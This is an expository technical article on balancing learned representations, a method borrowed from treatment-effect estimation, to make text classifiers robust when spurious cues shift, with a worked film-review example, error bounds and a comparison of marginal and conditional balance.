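# Balancing learned representations to make text classifiers robust when cues shift

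## Shifting cues and the analogy with treatment effects

Representation balancing trains a predictive model on data from two groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who did not. It rewards accurate predictions and penalises the model when its internal description of the inputs is distributed differently in the two groups. Johansson, Shalit and Sontag (2016) introduced the method in *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* to estimate how a patient would have fared on the treatment that the patient did not get. Researchers who work on text have since used very similar penalties to train classifiers that still work when some distracting property of the texts no longer correlates with the right answer. Their two groups are texts with and without that property.

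A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. It learns from labelled examples and picks up whatever in them helps to predict the label, including accidents of how the data were collected. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) illustrates this with a line from a film review, "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting". An ordinary sentiment classifier gave "Spielberg" more weight than "interesting" because the name appeared so often in positive reviews. But the review would still be positive if "Kevin" replaced "Spielberg", whereas it would become negative if "boring" replaced "interesting". The name is a *cue*, a property of a text that correlates with the label in the training data but should not decide the prediction. "Interesting" belongs to the *core signal*, the part of a text that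 bears on the label regardless of the cue.

Statistics alone can't supply the "should" in that definition. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as a pair of a label y and an attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). The word "interesting" meets that condition as well as "Spielberg" does. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, raise the same problem with statistical learning in general and borrow a test from causal reasoning, in which one changes the attribute and sees whether the label still applies. This test still leaves room for judgement. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, hold that whether a classifier should use a film's genre to predict a reviewer's verdict depends on what the analyst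 wants the classifier for. Someone therefore has to decide which cue counts as spurious, and every method that balances groups of texts takes that choice as given.

A model also does not necessarily use every cue in its training data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction", the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava removed surface features like this from the texts and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Of ten candidate features, the language model BERT depended on nine and the closely related RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data.

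Models can depend heavily on a cue. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a large language model whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases for which gender has no diagnostic value, and swapped one gender word while holding the clinical evidence fixed. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. Their main model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, is small, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models.

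### A worked example

Suppose a website sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the two labels are equally common. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, a label-to-text direction that the literature calls anti-causal. In the text-to-label direction, the text comes first, as when readers vote on whether a review helped them. The core signal is whether the wording is praising or critical. It agrees with the label in only 80% of reviews, because some people write ironically or make their verdict hard to find.

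The cue is whether the review names a certain director. In the training reviews, 90% of the positive ones name him and 90% of the negative ones don't, so the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time. Then he makes some bad films, and the agreement drops to 10% in the test reviews. Given the label, the cue and the core signal are independent, so, for example, positive reviews that name the director are as likely to use praising words as positive reviews that don't.

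A classifier that follows the cue is right on 90% of the training reviews and 10% of the test reviews. A classifier that follows the core signal is right on 80% of both. The trouble is that training has every reason to prefer the cue. Take a review that names the director in critical words. In training, the probability that it is positive is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%, so the best guess sides with the cue. The same holds for every other combination:

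| Director named | Wording | Share of training reviews | Positive in training | Share of test reviews | Positive at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | praising | 37% | 97% | 13% | 31% |
| yes | critical | 13% | 69% | 37% | 3% |
| no | praising | 13% | 31% | 37% | 97% |
| no | critical | 37% | 3% | 13% | 69% |

No classifier that uses only these two properties can exceed 90% accuracy in training, and the one that reaches 90% does not use the wording. Training on more reviews from the same source would only reinforce its reliance on the other property.

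A well-known earlier example of this kind uses images. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. In the version that *Fishr* (2021) describes, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set. Random label errors limit a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. A network trained in the ordinary way did well on the training data but worse than chance on the test data.

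Text data show a milder form of the same failure when their source really changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that detects substance abuse in notes from two hospital sites. One site first sends notes on patients selected for substance abuse and later sends its ordinary notes, but the classifier still tends to predict substance abuse for that site. The general pattern is that P(Y | Z), the probability of the label given the cue, changes between training and test. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) studied the same pattern on Twitter, predicting users' locations from their tweets when location and gender were correlated in the training data.

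To measure how much a shift hurts accuracy, Tan and colleagues made a label about four times as common in one source as in the other during training and reversed the ratio at test. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and cue, was 83% for drug abuse, 51% for hate speech and 37% for deaths in hospital. Stopping training earlier didn't help, because accuracy under the reversed ratio never came near accuracy under the original one.

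### Treatments and potential outcomes

The 2016 method of Johansson and colleagues starts from a different problem. It considers a unit x, such as a patient's medical record, and a treatment t that is either 0 or 1, such as one of two diabetes drugs. Each unit has two potential outcomes, Y₀(x) and Y₁(x), which here are the patient's blood sugar under each drug. We observe only the factual outcome, which is the one under the drug the patient took. The other is the counterfactual outcome. The effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference Y₁(x) − Y₀(x), which nobody can observe directly.

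One natural approach is to fit a function h(x, t) to the outcomes on record and then ask it for h(x, 1 − t), the outcome under the other drug. But the function then has to answer for a different mix of inputs from the one it learned on. The factual domain, the distribution of the data as observed, pairs units and treatments according to

P(x) P(t | x),

while the counterfactual domain contains the same units with the treatment switched:

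P(x) P(not-t | x).

If doctors gave drug A to 90% of their older patients and drug B to the rest, then 90% of older patients have drug A in the factual domain, but only 10% do in the counterfactual domain. The function is trained on few older patients who took drug B, yet most of its counterfactual predictions for older patients are for drug B. If the doctors had chosen each patient's drug by tossing a fair coin, the two domains would be identical and this problem would not arise.

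Johansson and colleagues classify this as *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs changes while the probability of the outcome given the input stays the same. Provided that the record covers whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, a given patient responds to a given drug in the same way in both domains, and only the frequency of the pairings differs.

The film reviews do not fit that description, because the relation between input and label changes. For a review that names the director in critical words, the probability of a positive label falls from 69% in training to 3% at test. A cue can reverse without changing this relation. In one variant of the coloured digits in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), colour's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 10%, but the probability of the label given the image stays the same. The digit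 determines the label completely, and colour affects only which images get into the data set. A classifier that has learned the digits gains nothing by also using colour, so it is unaffected when colour flips. In the film reviews, the wording is only 80% reliable, so the director's name adds information in training and is harder to give up. A guarantee that holds under covariate shift therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the film reviews until someone shows that it survives a change in the relation between input and label.

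### Representation and balance

The first layers of a neural network turn an input x, such as a text or a medical record, into a list of numbers, the *representation* Φ(x), and the later layers predict from that list. For text, the list can be as simple as the average of the vectors that a language model assigns to the text's tokens (words and pieces of words), as in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023).

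*Balance* is similarity between the distributions of a representation, or of a prediction, in two groups. In the 2016 method the groups are treated and untreated patients, and the training objective trades balance against accuracy on the factual outcomes. Johansson and colleagues motivate it with a case where almost no men received drug A. Predictions of how men respond to drug A are then unreliable, so a model does better to rely less on gender. A balance penalty encourages this because gender is what makes the two groups differ. The penalty can't replace the missing data on men, and the method works best with overlap, meaning that every kind of unit occurs with positive probability in both groups.

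When the analogy is applied to text, the two groups are reviews that name the director and reviews that don't. Their representations can match across the whole data set (*marginal balance*) or only among texts with the same label (*conditional balance*). The right choice depends on whether the label influenced the text or the other way round.

Several text methods use this kind of objective without deriving it from treatment effects. *Topics to Avoid* (2019) trains an encoder network to turn each document into a hidden representation from which one small network should be able to predict the label and a second, adversarial one should fail to predict the topic. Veitch and colleagues penalise differences between groups in the predictions themselves, deriving the penalty from a requirement on how predictions should behave when the cue changes. Although the penalties look similar, an accuracy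 gain from one of these methods does not confirm the 2016 error bound, which concerns outcomes under treatments.

### Where the analogy strains

In the analogy with treatment effects, the text is the unit, the cue is the treatment and the label is the outcome. In both settings, the training data contain many examples of some pairings and few of others (for instance, many praising reviews that name the director but few critical ones), and the model has to perform well when the rare pairings become common.

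The analogy begins to fail at the architecture. The 2016 method computes Φ(x) from the patient's record, then predicts from Φ(x) and the treatment t. It takes t as a separate input because the user wants to know the effect of t. In a text classifier, the cue is among the words from which the network computes Φ(x), and the user wants a prediction that ignores it. Copying the 2016 design literally, with the director's name as t, could produce a perfectly balanced Φ(x) and final layers that just return t. That classifier would score 90% in training and 10% at test, and the balance penalty would not reveal the problem.

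One experiment by Johansson and colleagues uses text but avoids this difficulty. Its units are 5,000 news articles, represented as word counts, and the simulated outcome is a reader's opinion of each article. The treatment is the device, desktop or mobile, on which the reader views the article. The device depends on the article's topic but is not part of its text. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle texts as units, but it doesn't test treatments that are part of the text.

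The unobserved quantity is also different, because it is a text for the review but an outcome for the patient, whose record x stays the same whichever drug the doctor picks. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text that would have existed had the cue been z and all else equal. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values of the cue, a condition that does not involve the label.

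This is also why "counterfactual domain" has two meanings in work on text. It can mean edited texts, in which only the cue is switched to see whether the prediction changes. It can also mean a changed link, tested on a new set of unedited texts in which the cue is associated with the label more weakly or in the opposite direction. Veitch and colleagues tested both on Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the cue. For the edited texts, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. For the changed link, they trained on reviews in which sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time, then tested on sets with progressively higher agreement. With readers' helpfulness votes as the label, a classifier without any balance penalty had fallen below chance by the time agreement reached 80%.

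The edited reviews of Kaushik and colleagues are also called "counterfactual", but their edits change the label and keep the cue. Crowd workers turned positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, with as few changes as possible, so a mention of the genre would usually remain. A recurrent network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original test reviews and 55.7% of revised ones; BERT's accuracy fell less. Some of the drop probably comes from the revisions themselves, since workers often reversed a verdict by adding sarcasm or a qualifier, which is hard to classify whatever the genre.

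In the worked example, the two meanings coincide only because of the numbers chosen. Switching the director's name in every training review, by deleting it where it appears and inserting it where it doesn't, lowers the agreement between cue and label from 90% to 10% and leaves the wording 80% reliable, which gives exactly the test data. If agreement at test were 50%, a classifier that follows the cue would get half of the test reviews right, but it would still change its answer on every edited review. For patients, the counterfactual domain follows from the factual one by formula, because each patient's treatment flips, but for text nobody knows in advance how far the link between cue and label will move.

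## The original balancing method and its error bound

Because each patient's counterfactual treatment is known, Johansson and colleagues could calculate how far the counterfactual domain lies from the factual one and penalise a model for the distance. Their method learns the representation Φ together with a function h that predicts an outcome from Φ(x) and a treatment. For n patients with records xᵢ, treatments tᵢ and observed outcomes yᵢ, it minimises

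(1/n) Σ |h(Φ(xᵢ), tᵢ) − yᵢ| + α · disc(Φ) + (γ/n) Σ |h(Φ(xᵢ), 1 − tᵢ) − y_j(i)|.

The sum before α is the factual error, the ordinary training error on the recorded outcomes. The term disc(Φ) is the *discrepancy*, the distance between the two domains after Φ has transformed the records. The analyst chooses α and γ, which set the weight of the other two terms relative to the factual error.

The sum after γ is the nearest-neighbour error, which stands in for the error on outcomes that nobody saw. To check a prediction for patient i under the drug she did not take, Johansson and colleagues compare it with the outcome of j(i), the most similar patient who did take that drug. They pick these neighbours once, from the raw records, so training can't lower the error by changing which patients count as similar.

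### Measuring the discrepancy

The discrepancy comes from research on domain adaptation, the problem of training on one distribution and predicting on another. For any two candidates for h, the squared difference between their predictions can be averaged over the factual pairs of patient and drug, and separately over the counterfactual pairs. The discrepancy is the largest gap between these two averages across all choices of two candidates. It is large when two candidates nearly agree on the observed data but disagree widely once the drugs are switched. In that case, the observed data aren't enough to tell which candidate to trust. The calculation uses no outcomes, so it can be done even though the counterfactual outcomes are missing.

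If h is linear, the discrepancy has an exact formula. Let p be the share of units that received the treatment, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average representations of the treated and untreated units. Then

disc(Φ) = p − 1/2 + √((2p − 1)²/4 + |v|²), where v = p μ₁ − (1 − p) μ₀.

(If fewer than half of the units are treated, the leading p − 1/2 should be 1/2 − p. Since p is fixed by the data, this doesn't affect which representation has the lowest penalty.)

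In the worked example, half of the training film reviews name the director, so p = 0.5 if those reviews are the treated group. Let Φ(x) be 1 for praising words and 0 for critical ones. Of the reviews that name the director, 74% are praising, compared with 26% of the others. This makes v = 0.5 × 0.74 − 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.24, and the discrepancy is also 0.24. So a representation that contains only the core signal is still penalized, because praise and the director's name tend to occur together in the training data. A representation that records only the name has group means of 1 and 0 and a penalty of 0.5.

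The choice between the two then depends on α. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever Φ(x) = 1, does not receive the name as a separate input, and trains without the nearest-neighbour term. Following the name gives a factual error of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5α, while following the wording gives an error of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.24α. The wording has the lower total once α exceeds about 0.38. But a classifier that ignores the review altogether has an error of 0.5 and no penalty, which is the lowest total once α exceeds 1.25. So α must lie between these two values for the classifier to drop the cue and keep the core signal.

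When the groups differ in size, the penalty can be large even if their average representations are equal. If p = 0.8 and both means are 1, then v = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the discrepancy is 0.3 + √(0.09 + 0.36), or about 0.97. If the treated mean were 0.25 and the untreated mean stayed at 1, the discrepancy would fall to 0.6, the lowest value possible for p = 0.8. Johansson and colleagues describe minimising the linear discrepancy as matching means, but they weight each mean by the size of its group. With unequal groups, the penalty can therefore be lower when the unweighted means differ than when they are equal.

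### Feature reweighting and a neural network

Johansson and colleagues built two versions of the method. Balancing linear regression (BLR) keeps the original features and multiplies each by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1. If the features are word counts, every word in the vocabulary gets one weight. A word that is much more common in one group than in the other raises the discrepancy, so its weight shrinks unless the word improves predictions enough to compensate. The constraint on the sum pushes many weights to zero.

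The balancing neural network (BNN) learns new features instead. Its first layers compute Φ(x), and the discrepancy is a function of their output. The treatment t is added only after those layers, as one extra input alongside Φ(x), and the remaining layers predict the outcome. The variant BNN-4-0 has four representation layers and a single linear output layer. BNN-2-2 has two representation layers, two non-linear layers after the treatment is added, and a linear output layer.

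BLR and BNN-4-0 use a linear h, which adds a fixed amount to the prediction when t changes from 0 to 1, so they estimate the same effect for every patient. BNN-2-2 can estimate different effects for different patients, but the discrepancy has no exact formula for its non-linear output layers.

As described, training has two steps. The first minimises the whole objective over Φ and h. The second keeps Φ, discards h, and fits a new h to the factual outcomes by ridge regression, a form of least squares that also penalises large coefficients. For the neural networks in their experiments, however, Johansson and colleagues fitted Φ and h jointly and dropped the nearest-neighbour term because it had not improved the results. The objective for the networks was therefore factual error plus a balance penalty, the form that most of the text methods also use.

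### What the theorem guarantees

The ridge regression in the second step is there because of the paper's Theorem 1, which compares two ridge regressions on the same representation. One learns from the factual outcomes. The other is hypothetical and learns from the counterfactual outcomes. The theorem limits how far apart their expected errors can be, on either domain:

(λ / μr) × (difference in expected error)² ≤ disc(Φ) + joint error.

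Here λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, r reflects the size of the representation, and μ depends on the loss function. The joint error is the lowest average error that a single linear function of Φ(x) and t could achieve across every patient's recorded and missing outcomes. A small right-hand side means training on the factual outcomes adds little error compared with training on the counterfactual ones.

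The joint error is the term that nobody can compute, since it contains the counterfactual outcomes. Johansson and colleagues replace each missing outcome with that of the nearest neighbour in the other group and add an allowance for the difference between the two patients. This assumes that the outcome under treatment t changes by at most K_t per unit of distance between records. If blood sugar under a drug changed by at most 2 mg/dL per year of age, and the nearest neighbour were three years older but otherwise identical, the substitution would be off by at most 6 mg/dL.

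The bound then contains the discrepancy, the error of the best linear fit to the factual and the neighbours' outcomes, and the average distance between neighbours multiplied by K₀ or K₁. Johansson and colleagues write that it uses only quantities that can be measured from the data, but K₀ and K₁ can't be, because they describe the true outcome functions. Their term doesn't depend on Φ, so it can be left out of training, but nobody can calculate the bound without them.

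This part of the bound can easily become useless for text labels. Replacing "interesting" with "boring" changes two word counts by one each, a distance of √2, and may change a review's label from 1 to 0, in which case K must be at least 0.7. If a review and its nearest neighbour differ by one in each of 100 word counts, they are 10 apart, and the allowance for the substitution is at least 7, although an error on a label between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. The assumption is easier to accept for blood sugar, or for an outcome that depends smoothly on an article's topics.

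### The News and IHDP experiments

In the paper's News experiment, a reader's simulated opinion of an article depends on the article's topics and the device used to read it. Johansson and colleagues fitted a topic model that describes each New York Times article as a mixture of 50 topics. They used the mixture of one randomly chosen article as a "mobile" profile and the average mixture of all the articles as a "desktop" profile. The reader's opinion was 50 times the article's similarity to the desktop profile, plus random noise. If the reader used a phone, 50 times the article's similarity to the mobile profile was added. Articles close to the mobile profile were also more likely to be read on a phone, which made the phone and desktop groups unbalanced.

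Johansson and colleagues therefore knew the true effect of the phone for every article. The models had to estimate that effect from counts of 3,477 words, without seeing the topics. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times.

A second experiment used IHDP, a standard benchmark built on records from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of child care and home visits. It covers 747 children, 139 of them treated, with 25 features for each child. The benchmark's designer simulated the outcomes and removed part of the treated group to create an imbalance.

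Both experiments measure error with PEHE (precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect), the root mean squared difference between the estimated and true individual effects. Despite the name, a lower PEHE is better.

| Model | Balance penalty | PEHE on News | PEHE on IHDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | no | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| BLR | yes | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| BNN-4-0 | yes | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Plain neural network | no | 3.8 | 1.9 |
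| Regression trees (BART) | no | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| BNN-2-2 | yes | 2.0 | 1.6 |

BNN-2-2 had the lowest error on both. Its lead over the plain network on News, 2.0 against 3.8, is far larger than the standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2. The balance penalty may not explain this lead, because the two networks also differ in architecture. The plain network receives the device as one more input next to thousands of word counts, while BNN-2-2 receives it two layers later, next to the 400 numbers of the representation. Architecture alone can have a large effect. On IHDP, BNN-4-0 has three times the plain network's error despite having the penalty, because it can't represent individual differences.

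A fairer test keeps the network fixed and varies α. Johansson and colleagues ran this test for BNN-2-2 on IHDP and found the lowest error near α = 1. They report no such test on News, so it is unclear how much of the gain on text came from balance.

The choice of settings also helped. Johansson and colleagues picked α and the other settings on separate simulated runs where they could see the counterfactual outcomes, which isn't possible with real data. They did the same for the competing methods, except the regression trees, which kept their default settings. The task was to estimate effects, not to classify texts, so the News result provides little evidence about accuracy when a cue shifts.

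### Separate heads and a bound on the error itself

Theorem 1 limits only the difference between two regressions, and both could be badly wrong by the same amount. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016) make this criticism in *Estimating individual treatment effect* and replace the bound with one on the error of the estimated effects. They also point out that a single treatment indicator can lose its influence when it enters the network next to a representation with hundreds of dimensions.

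To address the second problem, they give the network two output branches, or heads, one predicting the outcome under treatment and the other the outcome without it. Both heads start from the same Φ(x), so the representation learns from all patients, but each patient's outcome trains only the head for the treatment the patient received. The estimated effect is the difference between the two heads' predictions.

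They also measure balance differently, with an *integral probability metric*. This metric averages each function in a chosen family over each of two groups and takes the largest difference between the groups' averages. If the family contains all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the result is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one group must move to match the other group's distribution. Another family gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be computed from similarities between pairs of examples. In the film reviews, with the wording as the representation, the Wasserstein distance is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

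These distances ignore how large each group is. Unlike the linear discrepancy, they give a penalty of zero to two groups with identical representations even when one group is four times the size of the other. Shalit and colleagues instead account for group size by weighting each example in the factual error. If 80% of the patients are treated, each treated patient has a weight of 0.625 and each untreated patient a weight of 2.5, so both groups contribute equally.

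The new bound follows in two steps. The squared error in a patient's estimated effect is at most twice the sum of the squared errors in the two predicted outcomes, and one of those errors is counterfactual. The counterfactual error of the treatment head, for example, is its error on untreated patients. That can exceed its error on treated patients by no more than a constant B times the distance between the groups, provided that the head's error varies smoothly enough across representations. Adding everything up gives

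error in effects ≤ 2 × (error on treated + error on untreated + B × distance − 2σ²),

where σ² is a measure of the random variation in the outcomes. The first two errors are ordinary prediction errors, which one can estimate from data. In a randomised trial the distance is zero, and what remains is the task of fitting two functions well.

B is usually impossible to calculate, so Shalit and colleagues treat it as part of α. A network could reduce the distance by shrinking all its representations towards zero, without making the groups any more alike. B would grow to compensate, but a fixed α would not, so they keep the scale of Φ fixed during training. The proof also assumes that the record covers everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and that no two records share a representation.

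Shalit and colleagues call the network with the penalty counterfactual regression (CFR) and the same network with α = 0 TARNet. Comparing the two shows the effect of the penalty, a comparison that was missing for News. On IHDP, within the sample used for training and validation, the error was 2.2 for the earlier BNN, 0.88 for TARNet and 0.71 for CFR with the Wasserstein distance. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from BNN to CFR was therefore achieved without any balance penalty. Adding the penalty reduced TARNet's error by about a fifth, both in this sample and on new patients, where the error fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

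The BNN's error of 2.2 is also higher than the 1.6 that BNN-2-2 scored earlier on the benchmark. One possible reason is that Shalit and colleagues chose every method's settings without looking at the simulated counterfactuals, using nearest neighbours' outcomes instead. They also split the data differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The penalty made almost no difference on a second data set, Jobs, which combines a randomised trial of job training with a much larger group of people outside the trial. Since individual effects are unknown, Shalit and colleagues measured *policy risk*, the average loss from offering training to only the people the model expects to benefit. On people whose data were not used to fit the model, the risk was 0.21 with or without the penalty. They suspect the benefit did not show because they could evaluate the models only on the randomised part,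 where the groups are already balanced.

For a text classifier, the penalty is the useful part of the method. Separate heads for reviews with and without the director's name would let the network predict from the name alone. Entering the name as t in the 2016 design would do the same. Veitch and colleagues apply their penalty to a single prediction for all texts, and the derivation of that penalty does not depend on this bound.

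### Adding weights

If doctors give the two drugs to different kinds of patients, a fixed balance penalty forces Φ to blur some of the differences between patients to make the groups look alike, and more data won't fix this. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound and the training objective so that weights on the examples can do part of the balancing.

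Suppose doctors gave drug A to 90 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger ones, and gave drug B to the remaining 10 older and 90 younger patients. If each older patient on drug B has a weight of 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.56, each age group counts as about 50 patients, which matches the age mix of the whole population. This weighting doesn't require removing information about age from the representation, but half of what the model learns about drug B now comes from ten people. If outcomes vary equally within each age group, a weighted average over these 100 patients is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 36.

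The 2020 bound holds for any valid weights and includes both sides of this trade-off, the distance between the weighted groups and a variance term that grows as the weights become more uneven. When the groups are far apart and data are scarce, weights that only partly balance the groups can therefore give a smaller bound than weights that balance them exactly.

The new objective learns the weights along with Φ and h:

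weighted factual error + model complexity + α × (distance between weighted groups) + λ_w × (size of the weights).

The larger λ_w is, the closer the weights stay to uniform. Johansson and colleagues proved that a model learned with this objective approaches the best one in its class as the data grow. The proof requires overlap and an invertible Φ, and it still assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

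Their experiments on IHDP show why the extra freedom helps. With uniform weights, raising α reduced the error until α was about 1, but above 2 the error grew because the representation no longer carried enough information about the patient. In a deliberately small network, learned weights made the model less sensitive to an excessive α, and the best results came from a much larger α with weights that were free to vary. At small α the weights made almost no difference. In the same paper, Johansson and colleagues describe CFR's gain over TARNet as marginal and caution that IHDP is small, simple and only one sample of the problems an analyst might face.

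Their explanation for the weaker result on Jobs differs from the earlier one and bears more directly on text. Balancing helps most when the records contain features that predict the treatment but not the outcome, since the network can drop those without losing accuracy. IHDP has many features with no influence on the outcome, but someone had already picked the features in Jobs by hand, so there was little to drop. A cue in a text is harder to handle than the features in either dataset, because a classifier that drops the cue loses training accuracy.

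Later methods for treatment effects try to limit what balancing removes. *Cycle-Balanced Representation Learning For Counterfactual Inference* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2021) trains additional networks to reconstruct each record from its representation, to preserve more of the information that predicts outcomes. *Double Robust Representation Learning for Counterfactual Prediction* (Zeng, Assaad and colleagues, 2020) penalises a representation more when it needs more uneven weights to give both groups the same weighted mean. With those weights, the estimate of the average effect converges to the truth if either the model of the outcomes or the model of who gets treated is correct.

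## Choosing which groups of texts to balance

When applied to the film reviews, the 2016 penalty pushes the classifier towards marginal balance between reviews that name the director and reviews that don't. The penalty is only needed when the director's name correlates with the verdict, but in that case it goes wrong if the reviews are written to express the verdict.

### Why the 2016 recipe fails

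One problem is that covariate shift doesn't hold, as the fall from 69% to 3% in the worked example showed. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that shows what such a change can cost. Their two groups are the training data and the test data:

test error ≤ training error + distance between the inputs + change in labelling.

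The last term is the average change in the probability of a positive label for the same input. It is zero under covariate shift.

If a representation contains only the director's name, the distance is zero because half of the reviews name him in both data sets. The training error is 0.1, but the probability of a positive label changes by 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.9, equal to this classifier's test error. If the representation contains only the wording, the training error is 0.2 and both other terms are zero, because 80% of praising reviews are positive in either data set. The two representations are equally well balanced between training and test, so a penalty on that distance doesn't favor the better one. The comparison has to be between reviews that differ in the cue.

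Comparing those reviews as whole groups creates a new problem, because the core signal, praise, also differs between the groups. In training, 74% of reviews with the director's name use praising words, compared with 26% of those without it. The shares differ only because the name tends to come with a positive verdict, and positive verdicts with praise. Among positive reviews alone, 80% use praising words whether or not they name the director, and among negative reviews 20% do. The core signal therefore satisfies conditional balance but not marginal balance.

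A classifier that uses only the wording can achieve exact marginal balance only by treating praising and critical reviews alike, which leaves it with 50% accuracy. A classifier that also uses the name can reach about 57%, but only by using the name backwards, as evidence that a review is negative. For example, it can call every praising review positive, along with 65% of the critical reviews that omit the name, so that 74% of its predictions are positive whether or not the name appears. Its accuracy is 57% when the name agrees with the label 90% of the time, 70% when the agreement is 50%, and 83% when it is 10%. It beats the wording alone on the test reviews, but it still depends on the cue and would do badly if the director's fortunes recovered. Veitch and colleagues saw a possible instance of this reversed dependence on Amazon product reviews, where a marginal penalty made one classifier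 more sensitive to edits of the cue.

### A lower bound on the error

Any other classifier has the same problem, whatever information it uses from the text. Suppose it predicts "positive" for the same share q of the reviews in each group. Of the reviews that name the director, 90% are positive, so the error rate there is at least |0.9 − q|. In the other group, 10% are positive, so the error rate is at least |q − 0.1|. These two bounds add up to at least 0.8 for any q, and because the groups are equally large, the classifier is wrong on at least 40% of the training reviews.

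Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under marginal balance, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels. This holds for any network and any amount of data. It also applies to balanced representations, because predictions made from them are balanced too.

A weaker penalty lowers the limit but doesn't remove it. If the two groups' shares of positive predictions differ by d, their error rates in the film reviews must add up to at least 0.8 − d. For the classifier that follows the wording, d is 0.48, so the minimum is 0.32. Its error rates actually add up to 0.4, with 20% in each group.

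Zhao and Gordon write about fairness, where the cue is an attribute such as race or sex. Fairness researchers call marginal balance *demographic parity* and conditional balance *equalized odds*. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts the lower bound for demographic parity with criteria that compare the groups' error rates. When label rates differ between groups, a perfect classifier still satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

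Zhao and colleagues had proved a related bound for domain adaptation earlier that year. If a network computes its predictions from a representation, then

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ ½ × (label distance − representation distance)²,

provided that the label distance is at least as large as the representation distance. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With label rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a perfectly balanced representation, the right-hand side is about 0.27. The average error must then be at least 13%, a much weaker limit than 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight.

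Their example shows that marginal balance can also do harm when the label rates are equal. In one group the inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −½. In the other they lie between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes. If the representation shifts both groups onto the interval from 0 to 1, the distributions match perfectly, but each number has a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other. The two error rates of any classifier that uses this representation then add up to 1, even though the lower bound is zero.

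In experiments on three collections of digit images, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to make its representations indistinguishable across collections. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while training accuracy on the source collection kept improving. The collections contain the digits in different proportions, so the decline fits the theory, although it might have other causes too. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes algorithms of this type as "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ between domains.

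### Which balance the causal direction requires

Despite these results, conditional balance is the wrong choice for some texts. Veitch and colleagues derive the right condition from counterfactual invariance, which means that changing the cue would never change the prediction. They work out which statistical pattern the predictions must show if this holds.

To answer this, they divide a text into three parts: one that the cue doesn't influence, one that the cue influences but that has no bearing on the label, and one that is tied to both. A counterfactually invariant classifier can use only the first part, so its predictions must have the same statistical relation to the cue as that part does. Theorem 3.2 of their paper gives this relation for different ways the data can arise.

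**Conditional balance when the label shapes the text.** Suppose the label is a film's star rating and the cue is its genre. Fans of romantic comedies may give all films higher ratings than horror fans do, so genre correlates with rating and, through it, with how favourable the review's wording is. Among reviews with the same rating, genre gives no information about the part of the text that it doesn't influence. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) assumes the same structure for short biographies, with occupation as the label and gender as the cue. Occupation shapes the description of the person's work, while gender shows in names and pronouns.

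**The text-to-label direction with confounding calls for marginal balance.** Confounding means that an unobserved common cause influences both the cue and the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting helpfulness votes on reviews, with the review's sentiment as the cue. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may be more willing to click "helpful". Sentiment then correlates with the votes even if it doesn't affect them.

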